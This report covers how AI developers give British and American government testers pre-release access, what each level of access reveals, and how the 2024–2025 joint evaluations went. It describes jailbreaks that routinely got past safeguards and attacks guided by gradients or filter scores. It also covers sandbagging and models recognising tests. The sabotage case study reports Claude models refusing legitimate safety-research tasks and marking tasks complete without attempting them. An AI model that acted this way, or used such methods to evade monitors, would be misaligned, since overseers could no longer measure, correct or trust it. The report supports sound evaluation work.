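# What access AI developers give government testers before release

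## The kinds of access and what each lets a tester find out

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers do this themselves, and since 2023 a few governments have done it too, mostly by voluntary agreement. The model usually stays on the developer's servers. Government testers can send it questions, may get a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and are occasionally allowed to retrain it. What they can find out depends heavily on which kind of access they have.

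The two main government testers are British and American. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building its evaluation team since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in early June 2025, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). At the end of September 2026 President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, and the centre changed its name again, probably for that reason. By 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*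 (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its record dates from before that change, so this report uses CAISI throughout. Its mandate includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

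The models these bodies test are very large mathematical functions. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what the function does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and change the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights to themselves and offer API access, which lets outsiders send inputs and read outputs without receiving the weights.

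Safeguards stop a model from giving harmful help, and they sit in several places. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a refusal may come from the model's weights, because the developer trained it to decline, or from a separate filter around the model. The developer may also watch accounts for suspicious use. The US company Anthropic uses such filters on its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a safeguarded biology task or the model produces harmful output, and blocked requests go to a less capable model. This switching is on by default for Fable 5 and 5.1, according to Anthropic's help pages.

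Filters can change a model's score even on harmless tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Yet on paddo's reading of Anthropic's table, Fable scores 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The post attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks that involved no hacking.

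### How safeguards hide ability

Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in a test of dangerous skills, but its safeguards make it refuse 80% of the tasks, whatever their difficulty. It attempts the other 20% and succeeds at 60% of those, so it scores 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. If *c* is the share of tasks the model can do and *r* is the share it refuses, its score is *s* = *c*(1 − *r*).

A tester can't work out what a model is able to do from its score alone. A score of 12% could come from a model that never refuses and can do 12% of the tasks, or from one that can do all of them and refuses 88%. Counting refusals helps a little. If the model declined 80 tasks out of 100 and solved 12 of the other 20, the tester can estimate that it could do 60% of all the tasks, but only by assuming that the refused tasks were about as hard as the attempted ones. That's a poor assumption, because safeguards target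 the most dangerous requests. Without it, the tester knows only that the model could do somewhere between 12 tasks (if it would have failed everything it refused) and 92 (if it would have solved everything it refused).

Rerouting makes the result even harder to interpret. If a filter sends those 80 requests to a weaker model that can do 30% of them, the total is 12 + 24 = 36 successes, or 36%. That isn't the success rate of either model, and the tester may not notice the switch because no requests are refused.

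Bowen and colleagues measured both chemistry knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests in four models, all long since overtaken. To estimate knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right but complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely, but its knowledge score was 45%. A tester who had only the results from the dangerous requests would have rated the two models about the same.

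The sample is small, and picking the right option from a list is easier than producing an answer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, cautions that multiple-choice scores overstate what a model would reveal in response to open-ended questions. It also warns developers that tuning a filter can improve a service's safety score without reducing the model's underlying ability.

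### From API queries to a copy of the weights

**API queries.** A tester with only API access can do a good deal of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's methods at this level include rewording prompts, adjusting the settings that control how the model selects words, trying to break the safeguards, and scaffolding, which means wrapping the model in software that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. The tester can run question sets, test the model on simulated computer systems, or compare how people do on a task with and without the model's help.

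Testers can't try every possible input. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that there are so many that evaluators have to guess which ones matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example of a wrong guess. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and nobody found out until after its release.

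**Visible reasoning.** Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide or summarise it. The raw text gives a tester some evidence of why a model failed a task. For example, getting the chemistry wrong and working out the answer but withholding it can look the same in the final output. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer.

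**Switching off the input and output filters** lets a tester see the model's own behaviour, including any refusals it learned in training. This shows how the model would respond to an attacker who got past the filters. If the tester can also turn the filters back on, comparing the two runs shows what they contribute.

A **helpful-only model** is a version that the developer never trained to refuse harmful requests. With filters off as well, the refusal rate in the example drops to zero and the score rises from 12% to 60%. A helpful-only model is one kind of unsafeguarded variant, which is any test version with some or all safeguards reduced or removed. The labels developers use for these variants need checking. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" models without saying how often they refused, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests.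 Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have to build a helpful-only model specially when somebody asks for one.

Testers can't tell from a helpful-only model whether the public version is safe to release, because the public will never use the helpful-only model. UK AISI asks developers for access to both versions, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model.

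**Output probabilities.** An ordinary API returns the tokens the model generated. A richer one also returns each token's probability, usually as a logarithm. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 2%. A tester who asks ten times has an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of never seeing that option, and may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. A tester who can see the probabilities finds the 2% on the first try. This works best for short answers, because a long answer can be worded in countless ways, each very improbable. Casper and colleagues add that probabilities can guide attacks. The tester changes a prompt slightly, checks whether the model has become more likely to comply, and keeps the changes that help.

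**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on chosen data, which changes its weights. A tester can use it to remove refusals or to bring out an ability that prompting misses. A tester can also use it to imitate what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do with a fine-tuning service. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply while accuracy on the chemistry questions held up, which showed that the models already had the knowledge before their refusals were removed.

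**Internal activations and gradients.** Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result. With gradients, a tester can calculate which edits to a prompt are most likely to break a safeguard, instead of relying on trial and error. With activations, a tester can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the model's internal state, to check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A tester can also alter the activations directly to see whether the model does something no prompt had brought out. These methods have worked on open models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model by January 2026.

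**A copy of the weights.** A tester with a copy can run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot watch the tests or end them. This also avoids the problems that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists for evaluators who depend on a developer's servers: very low query limits, updates in the middle of a test that invalidate earlier results, and weaker versions of the model that the provider swaps in under heavy load without telling anyone. In principle, though, a copy adds no new kind of measurement. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. On their account, this permits every other technique that full access does.

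### What a low score can mean

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can do so, almost regardless of how much access the tester had. High scores are sometimes wrong because test questions leaked into the training data, the automatic grader erred, or the tester tuned the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, but a tester can look for these problems. UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring to avoid the last one. A high score also shows only that the model can do something, not when it would try or how reliably it would succeed outside the test.

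A model may score low because it lacks the ability, but also because it refused, a filter blocked its answer, the tester prompted it badly or ran out of time, or it failed on purpose. Testers with only black-box access to the public version cannot rule out any of these explanations. Using a helpful-only model with its filters off removes the refusals, and fine-tuning makes bad prompting a much less likely explanation. Examining the model's internals gives testers a chance of detecting deliberate failure.

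This is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's capability evaluation "a *lower bound*, not an upper bound", and recommends that developers publish the elicitation conditions with the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, similarly argues that if a paper doesn't report how testers tried to draw out an ability, its claim is only about a test set-up.

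*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone cannot set an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable enough model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. More time and more prompts do not solve this problem, but testing the model's internals might. The paper predicts that adding random noise to a concealing model's weights should push it back towards the answers it was hiding. A tester with control of the weights could check this.

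How much this matters in practice depends on how often models conceal things, which the theorem does not address. The milder claim is easier to accept. *The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability, and UK AISI admits it is far from showing the most that a well-motivated user could get a model to do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. Low scores also vary greatly in how strongly they suggest that a model lacks an ability. If a helpful-only model still fails after weeks of work and fine-tuning on the relevant material, that's fairly strong evidence that it can't do the task, while a score of 12% through the public API is hardly any evidence.

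### Names for the levels of access

Casper and colleagues describe access in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access is limited to a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives full access to them. They also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for access to what surrounds the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

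Charnock and colleagues divide access differently, into model access, information about the model, and time. They define three levels of access and match them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes the model access of the previous one.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, versions from earlier in training, helpful-only variants, visible reasoning, filters that switch on and off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
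| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, output probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester specifies, direct access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days |

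Even AL1 includes a helpful-only model and four working weeks, and Charnock and colleagues note that real testing windows are often much shorter. More of one kind of access usually doesn't make up for too little of another. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, is very hard to find through queries even for someone who has read all the training data, and a tester with one week can make little use of extensive documentation. One kind of access can still make up for a small shortage of another. Output probabilities, for instance, save time by reducing the number of samples a tester needs.

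Authors agree on the two ends of the scale and disagree about the middle.

| Access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | Not placed | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
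| Full activations | White-box | White-box | White-box |

From here on, this report uses Charnock and colleagues' terms. Visible reasoning, switchable filters and helpful-only models count as black-box access, since the tester still works only with what the model writes. Output probabilities and fine-tuning on the tester's own data are grey-box. Full activations, gradients and a copy of the weights are white-box. This makes "black-box" a broad term, covering both a paying customer's view of a model and a helpful-only version with every filter off. In the example above, the results for those two were 12% and 60%. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a government had black-box access unless it also specifies which version of the model the government queried.

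## The first joint tests and the short time allowed, 2023 to 2025

### What the companies promised in 2023

Britain was the first country to get leading AI companies to promise early access to their models, but the promise did not specify what kind of access. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces it to May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let British officials test its latest models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His staff then had to work out whether this meant a copy of the weights, a model running on government computers secure enough for classified questions, or just a link to the developer's own servers.

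Government officials asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because other governments would then want copies too, and because they had already spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. The officials soon decided they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

A company could still watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. According to TIME, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the British tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would keep classified information out of their prompts and would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. This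 method works for testing laboratory skills that carry over from one virus to another, but less well for testing what a model knows about a particular pathogen. Harmless questions also can't show how safeguards respond to dangerous ones.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, agreed on a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that working together to test the next generation of models was important, and that models should be tested for harmful abilities both before and after deployment. They didn't settle which version of a model a government would get, how long it would have access, or what would happen if it found a problem. Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders,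 top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risk, as UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* notes, but it was not among the governments that agreed to cooperate on testing. Under the testing statement, governments would see to the outside evaluation of models developed in their own countries, working where appropriate with governments that had "aligned interests".

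### A slow start in 2024

The companies soon wanted to know how long the agreed tests would take and what would happen if AISI found faults, according to China Daily's retelling of a February 2024 Financial Times report. Unnamed sources close to the companies pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests, and urged the institute to work faster.

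That spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI any model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without allowing time for British testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Other company sources worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases.

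It isn't clear that any company broke its word. Readers of the newsletter pointed out that nobody had published a written commitment to give AISI particular models, and one suspected that the "agreement" was only the Bletchley session. The newsletter then revised its opening paragraph. The Bletchley statement also partly supports Meta's argument, because it gave each government a role mainly in testing models developed in its own country. The companies did less than Sunak had told the public to expect, but the published text contained no specific promise from them.

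AISI described the situation more favourably. In its May 2024 progress report, it wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and confirmed that it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

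Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and AISI shared its results with the American institute. An online commentary titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that AISI's access must have been shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and because it described its techniques for getting the model to stop refusing as internal. This is an argument from silence, but nothing published at the time contradicts it.

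An agreement signed in April allowed the British and American institutes to share results and access. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing and shared model access among the agreement's terms. In August 2024, the American institute, CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before release. The parties later renegotiated those agreements. By January 2025, according to TIME, UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

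### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes published detailed results from two joint pre-release tests. One covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the other covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long obsolete, so the scores matter mainly as a record of what the institutes could learn from this kind of access.

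The institutes ran separate tests of the upgraded Claude in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They used sets of questions, tasks in which the model used software tools in a simulated computer environment, conversations with scientific experts, and attempts to break the safeguards. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the tests in one sentence.

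In their technical report on the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their time with the model only as "a limited period". They also give two release dates for the version they tested, 10 October and 22 October. If the earlier date is when they received the model, they had twelve days with it, but that date may be a mistake.

For o1, the institutes tested biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also lists the government experts who helped US AISI. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. OpenAI confirmed that both institutes had tested "a version" of o1, but it left their results out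 of its own safety report.

The table compares each new model with the best score among the older models that the institutes tested alongside it.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, Claude report | o1 | Best comparison model, o1 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking tasks (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
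| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine-learning tasks, 0% means the model made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The table uses the technical report's figure of 46% for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks, but the institutes' web summary gives 36%.

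In biology, only CAISI published results. Without tools, the upgraded Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 did about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools, so testing without tools would have understated both models' abilities.

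CAISI got past the upgraded Claude's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. AISI added some jailbreaks of its own and also routinely got around the safeguards. This was the clearest result of either exercise, because a successful jailbreak is informative even when the test is short.

The differences between models are much less certain. On the 40 public hacking challenges, the upgraded Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error on a score near 35% is about 7.5 percentage points, so a one-task gap is too small to show that either model is better. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved.

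The number of attempts also affected the score. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted one of these challenges as solved if o1 succeeded in at least one of ten tries. The model scored 45% on that measure and averaged 35% on a single try. This ten-point difference was as large as the gap between o1 and the best comparison model.

Scores for much the same models also shifted by about ten points in the few weeks between the two reports, which is more than several of the differences between models in the table. The o1 report compared o1 with the upgraded Claude and the three older models from the Claude test. None of these four scored above 36% on the apprentice-level hacking tasks in the Claude report, but one reached 46% in the o1 report. Their top score on general reasoning rose from 47% to 58%. On the machine-learning tasks, the upgraded Claude scored 57% in the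 Claude report, but no comparison model scored above 49% in the o1 report. The released Claude may have differed somewhat from the version the institutes first tested, but changes in the tasks, the software around the models or the number of attempts are more likely explanations.

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that often failed to call software tools or format its output correctly. The institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They ran all the tests, found remaining faults, fixed more of them and ran all the tests again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. These faults could account for some of o1's 17-point deficit in software engineering.

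This early version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. That probably helped the institutes measure the model's ability, but it meant that they had not tested the product the public would use.

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe to release. They called their findings preliminary and expected users to find ways to get more out of the models. They had also spent far less on each task than a human worker would cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get better results. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had.

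### What fits into a week

The institutes wrote in both reports that a longer test would have supported firmer conclusions. In 2024 UK AISI described three tiers of testing and how long each takes. The lightest uses automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If these produce something worrying, AISI moves to a second tier of manual work, such as developing new attacks and reading transcripts closely, which takes another one to two weeks. The most thorough tier includes extended work by outside experts and sometimes experiments with human volunteers, and can take several more weeks.

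A tester with less than a week can run the automated tests but may not have time to check and write up the results, and has no time for the next tier. If the tests turn up something alarming on the fourth day, the tester can follow it up before release only if the developer agrees to wait.

AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for this figure, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the time as one week. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had the same amount of time. Even a full week is a quarter of the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most models.

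Charnock and colleagues argue that testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. They can run existing question sets and try known jailbreaks, but they rarely have time to design new tests, write software suited to the model or repeat a run that failed. In the o1 test, for example, tool-calling faults would have lowered the scores even more if the institutes had been able to run their tests only once.

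Preparation can partly make up for the short testing time. A team that has already automated its tests can do much more in five days than one that starts from nothing, and AISI had been building its tests for almost two years when it received Sonnet 4.5. AISI can also continue testing after release, but by then the public is already using the model, and the results can no longer inform the decision to release it.

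Longer windows also have drawbacks. Developers have to assign staff to support the testers and may have to postpone a launch. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model can change so much during 20 working days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but with a less finished model, as happened with o1. Developers could reduce this problem by giving access early and then supplying the final version for a shorter second round, in which testers repeat their most important tests.

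### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving AISI access beforehand. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that TIME confirmed this in August. The article covers an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, which the campaign group PauseAI UK published on 29 August. The signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges on AI safety. They said that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent".

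The Bletchley participants had called for tests both before and after deployment, so testing Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release would meet half of what they had set out.

As in 2024, whether a promise was broken depends on how much one reads into a general statement. The Bletchley text didn't oblige Google to give this particular model to Britain. Still, when Politico investigated in 2024, Google DeepMind was the only company that had given AISI early access, and a year later it launched one of its most important models without doing so. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups were worried about Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relations with the testing bodies.

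### Looking for sabotage in an unreleased Claude

AISI has also used early access to study how models choose to behave, which is harder to test than ability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models would secretly undermine AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. The Claude models were Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic supplied before that model's release. They designed some scenarios after trying an earlier snapshot, so Anthropic had evidently given AISI more than one version before release.

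The team built its tests on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another. The evaluator, Sonnet 4.5 in these tests, plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools that the tested model calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or suspects a test.

In a typical scenario, the model might have to write training data that would make another AI system less inclined to protect itself from being replaced. A model that disapproved could do the job badly on purpose. The researchers varied the research aim, the kind of work, whether the system to be changed was the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For comparison, they included ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics.

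No sabotage was confirmed in any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small number of cases, but people checked a sample of these and found that all were false alarms. Usually the model had given a reasonable explanation for doing less than it could have.

This is some evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage, but it can't rule out a rare one. If a model sabotaged one task in a thousand at random, a tester would have a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage in 300 tasks. A model that sabotaged only when it was confident of escaping detection would be even harder to catch. The grader might also have missed some sabotage. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed example to calibrate it with, so they relied on people to read transcripts.

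Opus 4.5 Preview, as the study calls the snapshot, and Sonnet 4.5 also often refused to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Refusals depended mostly on the aim of the research. The two models objected, for example, to reducing a model's willingness to report wrongdoing, or argued that humans should oversee any work on their own training. The overall refusal rate did not differ when the research threatened to change the tested model itself.

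When working alone, the two models sometimes marked a task as complete without attempting it, and occasionally did the work after two or three automatic reminders. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help with the study itself when a researcher asked it to format text describing the scenarios.

Refusing openly is much better than secretly doing bad work, but it weakens the result, just as refusals weaken a test of ability. A model cannot sabotage a task it declines, so a finding of no sabotage covers only the tasks it accepted. A helpful-only model would accept more tasks, but it would have been trained differently, so its behaviour might not reveal much about the model that the public will use.

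The researchers also had to make the scenarios look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sent to Anthropic's servers, worked out how it operated, and built an imitation. They took their examples of real use from AISI staff. The imitation was good on ordinary programming tasks. When the researchers showed a model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test, even the best performer, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

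The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise. Models often pointed to the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which were unlike anything in the real transcripts. Better simulation may not solve this, because a test of how a model behaves in a high-stakes situation has to include one.

Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 Preview was as good as Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests, and slightly better in some settings. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recognise one.

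The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but this is hardly informative because GPT-5 may have considered the possibility of a test without leaving any text for AISI to read. AISI had access to the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not to GPT-5's, and GPT-5 also wrote little when it used tools.

The researchers also lacked access to the unreleased Claude snapshot for one comparison of how realistic the scenarios looked, so they used the final Opus 4.5 instead. They expected this to make little difference, since the two versions had given very similar results on related measures. All their methods relied on what the models wrote. Opus 4.5 Preview's comments differed from its answers to direct questions, which left unresolved whether it recognised tests without mentioning it. A tester with access to activations could have trained a probe to look for signs of this.

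## Unsafeguarded variants and inside information: the OpenAI and Anthropic safeguard tests of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic between them gave government testers things that ordinary customers never get: models without safeguards, the written reasoning of programs that watch for misuse, and records of weaknesses the companies already knew about. Most of this was meant to help the testers attack the safeguards. Both companies described the work on 12 September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI had already published some details in its system cards, the safety reports released with new models.

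### The safeguards under attack

By mid-2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would assume that its newest model was useless to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, so both added filters.

In May, Anthropic added filters called Constitutional Classifiers to Claude Opus 4. At first they blocked only content about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote down which uses were prohibited, borderline or clearly fine, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the filters on them.

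In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites for its user, with two filters. According to OpenAI's system card (*ChatGPT agent*), a fast filter picks out anything to do with biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, the monitor, which decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse and bans accounts. GPT-5, released in August, had the same filters.

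Both companies worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a subject instead of just one. They expected an amateur to need help over weeks or months, so a single answer would not help much.

### What each company supplied

OpenAI describes giving AISI much more access than it gave CAISI. AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI switched off account bans so that the testers could continue after being caught. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. The two teams met about once a week.

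CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. The September post describes this as a test of the agent's security against hackers. In the agent's system card, however, OpenAI writes that both institutes received prototypes so they could attack the biological safeguards, and a set of questions to use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, both also received GPT-5 before release and tested its safeguards and its hacking, biological and chemical abilities. CAISI tested GPT-5 under a newly signed agreement that covered tests before and after release.

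Anthropic reports that both institutes tested several versions of its filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out. Elsewhere it mostly refers to "government red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, without saying which government they worked for.

| | OpenAI to AISI | OpenAI to CAISI | Anthropic to the two institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded variants | Helpful-only models with "certain guardrails removed" | No mention | Helpful-only models and completely unprotected versions |
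| Prototype safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, several early versions |
| Partial protection | Single safeguards and account bans switched off | No mention | A range of versions from no protection to full protection |
| Signals from the filters | The monitor's written reasoning | No mention | Filter scores |
| Internal documents | Rules on biological misuse, design of the monitor | No mention | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, safeguards reports, detailed content rules |
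| Repeated access | From May 2025 through two releases | ChatGPT Agent before and after release, GPT-5 before release | New versions as Anthropic improved the filters |

"No mention" doesn't mean that CAISI went without. OpenAI may simply not have published everything.

Most of the model access in the table is black-box, but access to the filter scores is grey-box. The scores are useful because an attacker normally learns almost nothing from a blocked request. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and rewording a request lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.70. A customer would see the same refusal both times, but a tester with the scores would know that the change had helped. The monitor's reasoning gives testers similar feedback in words. Neither company mentions letting the institutes fine-tune a model, read its activations or hold its weights.

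### Why one version is not enough

A tester has to leave a safeguard on to test it, but also needs a helpful-only model for comparison. An answer that gets past a filter may be vague or wrong, so the tester can only judge how much the attacker gained by checking what the model would have written without safeguards.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) compares jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model. The jailbroken answers came from a public contest on an earlier set of filters, in which contestants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic scored answers by the number of specific details they contained. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed scored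 4.8 points and helpful-only answers scored 7.0.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. That's plausible, but the contest exaggerates the effect. As Anthropic acknowledges, contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so they had no reason to seek a fuller answer. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only ones.

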